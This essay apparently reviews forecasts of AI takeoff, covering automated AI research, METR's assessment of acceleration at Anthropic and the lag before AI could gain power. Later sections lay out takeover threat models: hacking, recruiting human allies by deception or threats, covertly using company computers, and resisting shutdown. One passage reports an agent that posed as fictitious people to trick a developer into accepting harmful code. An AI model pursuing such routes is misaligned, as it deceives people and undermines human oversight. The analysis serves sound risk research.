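Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and optimizing algorithms, but slowly at everything else. A takeover that depended mainly on hacking might then become possible much earlier than one that depended on politics.

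### Letting the hardware grow

All the calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed, but the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If AI does all the research, its effort is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by A. When r is below 1, software growth no longer fades away. It settles at a steady rate:

growth rate of software = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of hardware

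With r = 0.8, software eventually grows four times as fast as hardware and doubles about every seven weeks. Five doublings in the earlier example then take about 12 months instead of 20, almost as fast as with r = 1.2 and a fixed number of chips. This assumes that the company's stock of research chips grows as fast as the world's and that no other bottleneck appears. Even so, an r slightly below 1 is much less reassuring if companies can keep buying chips.

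Better AI can also help pay for those chips, because it brings in revenue that buys more computing power, which produces still better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could alone.

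In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning infinite growth by a fixed date. Ord's proof is a good reason not to take the infinite growth seriously. The simulation is more useful for showing that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. Burtsev finds something similar for companies. If improvements spread between them, the industry can amplify its own progress even when no single company could.

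These wider loops are slower than the software loop because chip factories and data centers take years to build. People can also stop them from being built, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

The AI Futures Model includes growing computing power, but not the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production during the takeoff. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland's personal forecast has faster takeoffs than the model. Halstead caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years or leaves its length unlimited, with all four options equally likely. He thinks accounting for automated hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

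### Whether the loop could sustain itself in September 2026

AI can speed up research long before the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, training computing or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

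The first quantity is r under another name, and the paper sets it to 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the third quantity about 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in April 2026, which is about 9% a point when compounded over those 16 points. The staff would have had to report a nearly twelvefold speedup to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and because research also needs chips, faster staff raise total research effort by less than their own speedup.

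On these numbers the feedback was not yet strong enough, though the authors think it is getting stronger. The conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the whole gain had come in the last nine, the recent figure would have been at the threshold. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the feedback is strong enough. The paper also came out before METR's November report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past.

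Passing the test wouldn't guarantee an explosion either, since any of the three quantities could fall later. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation.

### Reading a takeoff estimate

A takeoff estimate means little without its starting milestone, its final milestone and its assumption about hardware. The estimates in the next table measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

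| Estimate | Start | End | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: about 1.5 years | Full automation of AI research | AI progress is ten times as fast | Software improvements alone |
| Davidson and colleagues: within six years | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Infinite growth in the equations | Grows, partly because of AI |
| Halstead's possible minimum: six months | Automated coder | TED-AI | Grows, without extra help from AI |

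The six years in the second row are consistent with the year and a half in the first, because progress could become ten times as fast early in a process that takes several more years to reach its mathematical limit.

Changing the starting point of a takeoff can alter the estimate of its length as much as changing r. A takeoff measured from the automated coder, for example, includes the time AI needs to acquire research taste. In the example with r = 1.2, the first five doublings take as long as all the later ones combined, so a forecaster who starts measuring five doublings later reports a takeoff half as long.

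## Checking whether AI research is already speeding up

If better AI is already speeding up the research that produces it, the effect should appear inside the leading AI companies before it appears anywhere else. The figures that companies and outside researchers gave for this in 2026 range from a few percent to more than tenfold. Many of them don't contradict one another, because they measure different things:

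- the share of code that AI writes
- how much faster individual employees work
- how much faster the company makes useful discoveries
- how much faster its models improve

Takeoff depends on how fast the models improve. That pace is hard to measure, and it usually increases far less than the pace of employees' work. The share of code written by AI is easy to count and more newsworthy. By May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as before AI wrote most of it, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

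### How AI can write most of the code and change little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's researchers spend 40 of every 100 working hours on code and 60 on planning, reading, meetings and interpreting results. AI then takes over 80% of the code, which used to take the researchers 32 hours. They now spend 8 hours giving it instructions and checking its output, plus 8 hours on the remaining code. The same work takes 60 + 8 + 8 = 76 hours, so the researchers are about 1.32 times as fast.

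Discoveries also need experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments stays the same, research speeds up by the square root of 1.32, or about 1.15. Models also improve because companies keep buying computing power, which they would do anyway. In Thomas Kwa's timeline model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so software provides about 63% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Putting these together gives

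speedup of capability progress = 0.37 + 0.63 × √(speedup of workers)

AI that writes 80% of the code makes workers 1.32 times as fast, but the models improve only about 9% faster. If AI wrote all of the code instantly but did nothing else, the other 60 hours of work would remain, and the models would improve 18% faster.

The table below applies the same formula to other estimates. The lowest real estimate is a guess of about 1.55x from Redwood Research's spring post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responded to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey.

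| Speedup of workers | Where it comes from | Speedup of research | Speedup of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32x | The invented example | 1.15x | 1.09x |
| 1.55x | Redwood Research's guess | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 2x | 1.63x |
| 6.7x | What a doubling of progress requires | 2.6x | 2x |
| 12x | Informal polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 3.5x | 2.55x |

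Redwood Research's own conversion is slightly more generous and turns a fourfold speedup of workers into 1.75x for AI progress.

The invented example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes little effort to produce, they might use it to replace some of their other work, for instance by trying ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try. Kwa (2026) used this possibility to argue that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies a large real gain in productivity. If researchers spent half their time on code and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore doesn't fit fixed proportions unless most of the extra code is waste. Kwa found that, on standard economic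 assumptions, coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

Kwa assumed that a line of code written in 2026 is as good as an older one and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and a commenter on his post gave a plausible reason to doubt it. Teams might test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

The same problem affects surveys that ask people how much faster they work. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) instead asked how much more value people created with AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than they could without it, but the dashboard may add little value to the project.

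### What the companies measure themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This index is a closer measure of research than a count of code. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and estimated that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

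The index has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time, staff would get through all the work about 1.35 times as fast, and by the formula above the models would improve only about 10% faster. The effect could be larger if Claude leads the work that was delaying everything else, but the index doesn't show whether it does.

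OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in. A system that needs this help can still be useful, but a company can't run thousands of copies unsupervised. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

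Some internal tests give far larger numbers. Tom's Hardware reports one in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But Anthropic's engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements to the code that trains its real models, so a model that does this well on the test might not make real training much faster.

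Outsiders have checked few of these figures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions badly. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of AI speeding up research a lot before it could do all of it.

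A small outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), looked at the quality of the research. They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

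Two papers are a small sample, and someone who has already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Both companies have also released better models since. But the result fits the bottleneck calculation well. The agents had largely taken over the part of research that resembles software engineering, yet they still didn't produce good research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

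None of this measures how fast the models are improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led forecasters to bring their dates forward in November. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk wrote it after working with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October.

Anthropic gave METR more access than any AI company had given outsiders before. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic improvements, the computing power used in each kind of training, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff by team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with the two researchers it thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic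 withheld information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about as much progress in a year as it used to make in two.

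The unreleased models matter a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. Without them, the result could be explained as a single jump with Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes the newer models.

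METR's overall estimate of about 2x applies only to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical one because the index may be misleading. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the index has also sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. Most of METR's team, but not all, agreed with the estimate of about 2x.

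METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, and applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues put into their forecasting model. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping human researchers far more than it was making discoveries on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

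METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, algorithmic ideas or chips for experiments, and found no significant obstacle. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR's finding is compatible with the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who expect data to run short only after 2028. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark can see internal data that most forecasters can't, so their authorship makes this possibility somewhat more credible. But these extrapolations depend on trends in task length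 continuing, and they don't measure whether research has already sped up.

### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state whether they depended on the removed material, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, and that even people who saw everything were unsure how to combine the evidence.

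Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the danger worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

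His reason is fair, but the redactions weaken some of METR's claims much more than others. The public report gives the 1.9x figure, its interval and the index behind it. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the speedup. The claim about the cause matters most for takeoff, because a speedup from any other source wouldn't reinforce itself.

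### Anthropic's own answer

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less sure of this because models were scoring near the top of its most concrete tests, which could no longer measure further improvement. In September it still found no sustained 2x acceleration, although the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already gave a speedup of at least 1.5x.

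METR's estimate doesn't flatly contradict the September finding, because a speedup of 1.5x is at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and METR had data from models that finished training after Anthropic wrote the card. METR was more critical of the August report. After comparing it with a private version and other unpublished data, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

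Early in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it said in a new filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both documents can be right, because the filing counted what Anthropic expected from future models and the card assessed only one existing model.

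So the filing shows that Anthropic, which had access to all of the redacted evidence, expected research to double in speed. It doesn't independently confirm that this had already happened. The company had reasons to either overstate or understate the speedup, since fast progress appeals to investors and a crossed safety threshold may not.

### Whether AI caused the speedup

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She calculated how much AI would have to help researchers if it had doubled overall progress. After allowing for growth in computing power, she estimated that the company would need to find software improvements two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, that would take four to nine times as much labor. Easy ideas run out sooner when progress has been fast for several months, so she guessed that the company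 would by now need about ten times as much.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would speed up research less, because the assistants would get in one another's way.

She says this matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

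The match is also less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's answer depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiments. If labor had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, speeding up software improvements 2.6-fold would take about 24 times as much labor instead of 6.7 times. By the same reasoning, someone who doesn't believe that assistants have made researchers ten times as fast has a reason to think that something else caused much of the acceleration.

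Faster AI progress has several possible explanations. One, proposed by nostalgebraist, is a late benefit from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. In April, Epoch compared how well straight lines and bending curves predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and identified reasoning models as the driver. A new training method can therefore speed up progress across the industry without AI doing much of the research.

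Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which examined the jump at Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might have been unusually large, in which case progress could return to its old pace. METR's finding on training compute counts against model size as an explanation for the whole year. The Forecasting AI Futures post also suggested that Anthropic might optimize its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's independent ones. METR's published evidence doesn't rule this out.

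The whole industry can seem to accelerate when a different company takes the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that time OpenAI kept growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. METR's estimate avoids this problem because it compares Anthropic only with itself.

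METR may well be right that AI caused most of the acceleration by October. It saw evidence that outsiders can't evaluate, and the researchers had expected to find less. But the published evidence that there was a speedup is much stronger than the published evidence that AI caused most of it.

### From mathematics to machine learning

Christiano uses a different kind of evidence, the burst of AI mathematics in October 2026. In September, OpenAI had claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

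Christiano infers that something similar could happen in machine learning. If AI can go from occasional help to hundreds of results in one research field, then the poor papers in Kirgis's test are weak evidence about what agents will do in a year. The inference depends on how similar that field is to machine learning.

A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing a machine-learning idea requires training runs on scarce chips, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Mathematicians had also already stated many of the problems worth solving, whereas a large part of AI research is deciding what to try. Finally, each of the 722 theorems can be valuable on its own, but improvements to a model are useful only if they work together.

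In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research nevertheless resembles mathematics, because it has many measures that a computer can check. The most basic is how well a model predicts text that it wasn't trained on. Others include how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open math problems it solves, and whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

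Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that defining a good measure is most of the work, because data and tests that a model can't game are slow and expensive to build. Patel answers that real advances in learning tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, for example, and it also proved good at generating text and images. This makes a false improvement easier to spot, since it would have to raise scores on many tests to look real. Checking many measures doesn't help much with choosing the next idea, however. METR's staff also recently found that the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useless.

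The other objection is that progress comes from better data, which AI can't simply produce. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in other fields, so an automated researcher could do it too. This is a good answer for pre-training on text, but it is less convincing for skills that need feedback from laboratories, factories or customers.

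A reader named Jim objected that he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel largely agreed about ordinary jobs, and he thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos. But he claims that AI could become very good at the narrow job of AI research and compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and that the resulting models would then be good at other jobs too. If Patel is right, Jim's experience would look the same until shortly before the acceleration reached him.

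Ramez Naam's evidence is harder to answer in this way, because it concerns AI research itself. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he judged the trend in OpenAI's models' performance on the company's real research tasks to be flat. His figures and METR's could both be correct, since they describe different companies and METR's measure uses easily checked tasks, the kind on which AI improves fastest. If progress has doubled on benchmarks and barely moved on real research, the feedback loop is weaker than the benchmarks suggest.

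Christiano raised his probability of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, which moves the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1. In effect, he treated what he had learned in the two months before his November lectures as about twice as likely in a world where acceleration lasts as in one where it doesn't. That seems a moderate response to a period that included both the October mathematics and METR's report, since a year of doubled progress could also come from a one-off gain.

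Cotra's calculation suggests a way to tell a one-off gain from a lasting one. Ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If that help stopped growing, Anthropic's index would gradually bend back toward its old trend.

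## Estimating the step from superhuman software to power over the world

Even if the acceleration lasts and an AI company ends up with software that outthinks human experts in every field, that software will run on chips that people own, guard and supply with electricity. Forecasters have studied the lag between such software and the power to defeat human institutions much less than the acceleration itself. Their estimates of the lag range from almost no time to decades.

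Christiano's dates imply that AI will be able to overthrow a government at about the same time as it becomes superintelligent. In the November interview that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. He also called it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

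### Outnumbering humanity

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems could defeat all of humanity without being superintelligent, if they were as capable as people and outnumbered them.

His calculation relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it:

copies that can run for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

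Karnofsky took his estimates from Cotra's biological anchors report and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Illustrative round numbers give a similar answer. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

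Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million copies. He put this at more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thought their number could quickly reach billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on fewer.

The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, perhaps because it reasoned at length before acting, the number would fall from 300 million to 3 million. Chan and colleagues' estimate for one leading developer, at least millions of top researchers, is closer to the lower number. If training took only three months, though, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once as the formula gives.

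Karnofsky also assumed that each copy could do anything a person working remotely could do and, for the sake of argument, that the copies would work together against humans. Without the second assumption, hundreds of millions of copies would be workers serving different customers, not a united force. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents could coordinate without permission, but not that hundreds of millions could.

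The size of a population is also an imperfect guide to its power. Britain ruled India, which had many times its population, because it had better weapons, better organization and Indian allies. Karnofsky asks people who doubt that software without bodies could be dangerous to imagine an enormous population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. The comparison makes the threat vivid, but it leaves out the AIs' main weakness. They would be running on their enemies' servers, so they would be within reach in a way that people on another planet would not.

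### What AI could do with its abilities

In his second Hinton lecture, Christiano grouped AI's possible advantages over humans into hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. These advantages would take different amounts of time to turn into power.

Hacking would probably be the fastest route to power, because the targets are already online and an attack doesn't require a factory. Keeping control of the hacked machines would be harder, since their owners can disconnect them and restore the data from backups.

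Persuasion could give an AI human accomplices, who can sign contracts, open bank accounts and walk into buildings. There is some evidence that AI systems will try this. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute from an unusually permissive cybersecurity test. An agent built by Anthropic posed as fictitious people and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting harmful code. The attempt did no known harm, and tricking one developer is much easier than winning over an army.

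Seizing existing robots would help an AI less than it sounds. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI estimate that the world made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but most were vacuum cleaners. It made only about 16,000 humanoids, and most can't do much useful work. The 16 million drones made that year are more worrying, particularly the military ones.

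New weapons would probably take longest, since somebody would have to test and manufacture them.

Nobody can say which software flaw a future AI would exploit. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI takeover, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that forecasters can still judge the broad routes to power. He compared this to knowing that a great chess player will build a strong position and later turn it into captures, without knowing the moves. That is a fair answer to people who demand an exact plan, but the comparison is limited because forecasters disagree about how much a superhuman persuader could do, while the powers of a chess piece are fixed by the rules.

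Having several routes shortens the lag, because AI needs only one to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four routes had a 20% chance of giving AI enough power within a year. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. But the same defenses would block several routes at once, so the probability should be lower. It could fall below 20% if a takeover needed two or more routes to work together.

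### Why the lag could be long

AI depends on human labor far more than humans depend on AI. People mine the materials, make the chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that break. Cotra guessed that AI currently needs tens of millions of these workers.

Physical experiments also take time. A superintelligence might need far fewer attempts than a human team to get a new machine working, but it would still have to build and test the machine. Even if it thought a thousand times faster than people, steps such as cooling metal or growing cells wouldn't speed up as much.

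Defenders will have AI too. Before anyone builds a system that could take over, governments and companies will probably have somewhat weaker ones that can repair insecure software and watch for intruders. Karnofsky replied that a balance of power among many AI owners wouldn't help if the AIs cooperated with one another against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with the humans. His reply is correct if the defenders' AI joins the attack, but if much of it stays loyal, the comparison of total strength favors the humans.

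Humans could also turn the AI off if they noticed the danger and agreed to act. Christiano thinks both would be difficult. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him saying that an AI could recruit allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, people in the street might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government or tech company was abusing AI. According to BetaKit, he also warned that giving up AI would be risky for anyone whose rivals kept using it.

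Christiano's argument applies best to AI that is already everywhere. Shutting down one laboratory's unreleased model would require far fewer people to agree.

### Gaining power through people

An AI doesn't have to replace the workers it depends on if it can get them to keep working. Human rulers have always relied on other people to grow food and make weapons.

Karnofsky described several ways this might start. AIs could win allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies could buy property and run servers for them, and the authorities might struggle to see the danger because the property would legally belong to humans. AIs could also secretly use a company's computers for their own plans while making it look as if the machines were doing ordinary work. They might make a deal with a government that wanted their help. Once they had a secure base and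 could retaliate strongly enough, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

Humans could do most of the work of giving AI systems power, without any coercion. If AI gives better advice than people, companies that follow it will tend to beat companies that don't, and armies will face the same pressure. Officials might still have the right to overrule the AI but no longer be able to tell when they should. AI systems would then already be giving many of the orders by the time they turned against humans.

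The lag is then the time AI needs to get enough people to obey it, or to make them too dependent to refuse, and no longer depends on robots. In the future Christiano pictured in 2023, where institutions have already handed authority to AI, the lag is close to zero. If AI has to recruit strangers from inside a closely watched data center, the lag could be years, and one person who reports being approached could end the attempt.

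Better direction could also make human workers much more productive. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this the first stage of such an explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical production driven by AI. They estimate that AI could make individual workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive, while about twice as many people did manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output, and they think this could happen within a few years. They call their work a rough research note, and the factor of three for organizations seems particularly hard to check. But an AI that controlled even a small part of such an economy could have human workers build its weapons rather than wait for robots.

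### How long the physical work would take

The slowest route to power is for machines to take over the physical work as well. Automation would probably spread from AI research. AI that can do that research can probably also design better chips, since engineers already do that work on computers. But factories still have to make the chips, and making many more takes new factories, new power plants and the equipment for both. Machines become fully independent of humans only when they can do all of that.

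Denain and Rivière asked how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assumed that money would be almost unlimited, but that ordinary people would manage the expansion and robots wouldn't help build robots.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate by end of 2030, clearly achievable | Yearly rate by end of 2030, plausible |
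|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Part of the delay comes from building factories. With unlimited funding, a new one takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although refitting an American car plant can take as little as six months. The supply of parts also limits production. A humanoid robot needs about six planetary reducers, which are gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses.

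Suppose the world made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled production every year after that. The total would reach 30 million by the end of 2032 and 70 million by the end of 2033. If each replaced one worker, that might be enough to do the work of the tens of millions of people AI now depends on. The total would pass a billion in 2037, enough to replace a large share of the world's manual workers. So the physical lag would be around five years for AI that only had to keep itself running, and around ten for AI that had to run everything.

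AI managers would presumably be faster than the ordinary ones Denain and Rivière assumed. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what every industry buys from every other to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. If the machines could build a second set of everything they needed in a year, including the mines and power plants, the economy would double in a year. The article estimates that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the same estimate, says the estimate holds even under heavy regulation.

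Davidson and Hadshar also expect fully automated factories to double about once a year at first. They then expect the growth rate to double with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. At a steady one-year doubling time, a thousandfold increase takes ten years. If the growth rate doubles gradually over every five doublings, it takes about six years. If the growth rate doubles with every doubling, it takes only two years, and the last doubling takes less than a day. Some limit would surely apply before then, if only the time needed to move materials between factories. One reader of *The industrial explosion* thought its minimum doubling time was already too low for factories that run on solar power.

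These estimates describe what is physically possible after full automation, and people could prevent much of it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still advised against high confidence, because nobody knows how strict regulation will be or how tight the physical bottlenecks are.

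Cotra's dates put only about a year and a half between supremacy in AI research and parity in AI production, which leaves less time for the physical work than these figures suggest. Even if her dates are only a rough guide, a gap that short seems to require either a large number of useful robots already in place or AI that builds them much faster than humans could.

Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial after production supremacy, partly because making chips and electricity requires such varied physical skills. She expects AI that has mastered these skills to beat humans at any physical task with a clear result, such as launching something into space or blowing something up. Planned Obsolescence puts this stage well past the point where AI can only just survive by itself. It is therefore best to treat production supremacy as the end of the lag, unless AI has already gained power by another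 route.

### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a long lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent AI would be powerful only to the extent that people gave it tools and authority.

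Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and other organizations have to rearrange their work around those products. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Safety rules and the harm mistakes can do slow adoption further in places like hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

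Axios similarly argues that even if there were an intelligence explosion inside the AI companies, firms would still have to redesign their work, governments would need expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust the systems.

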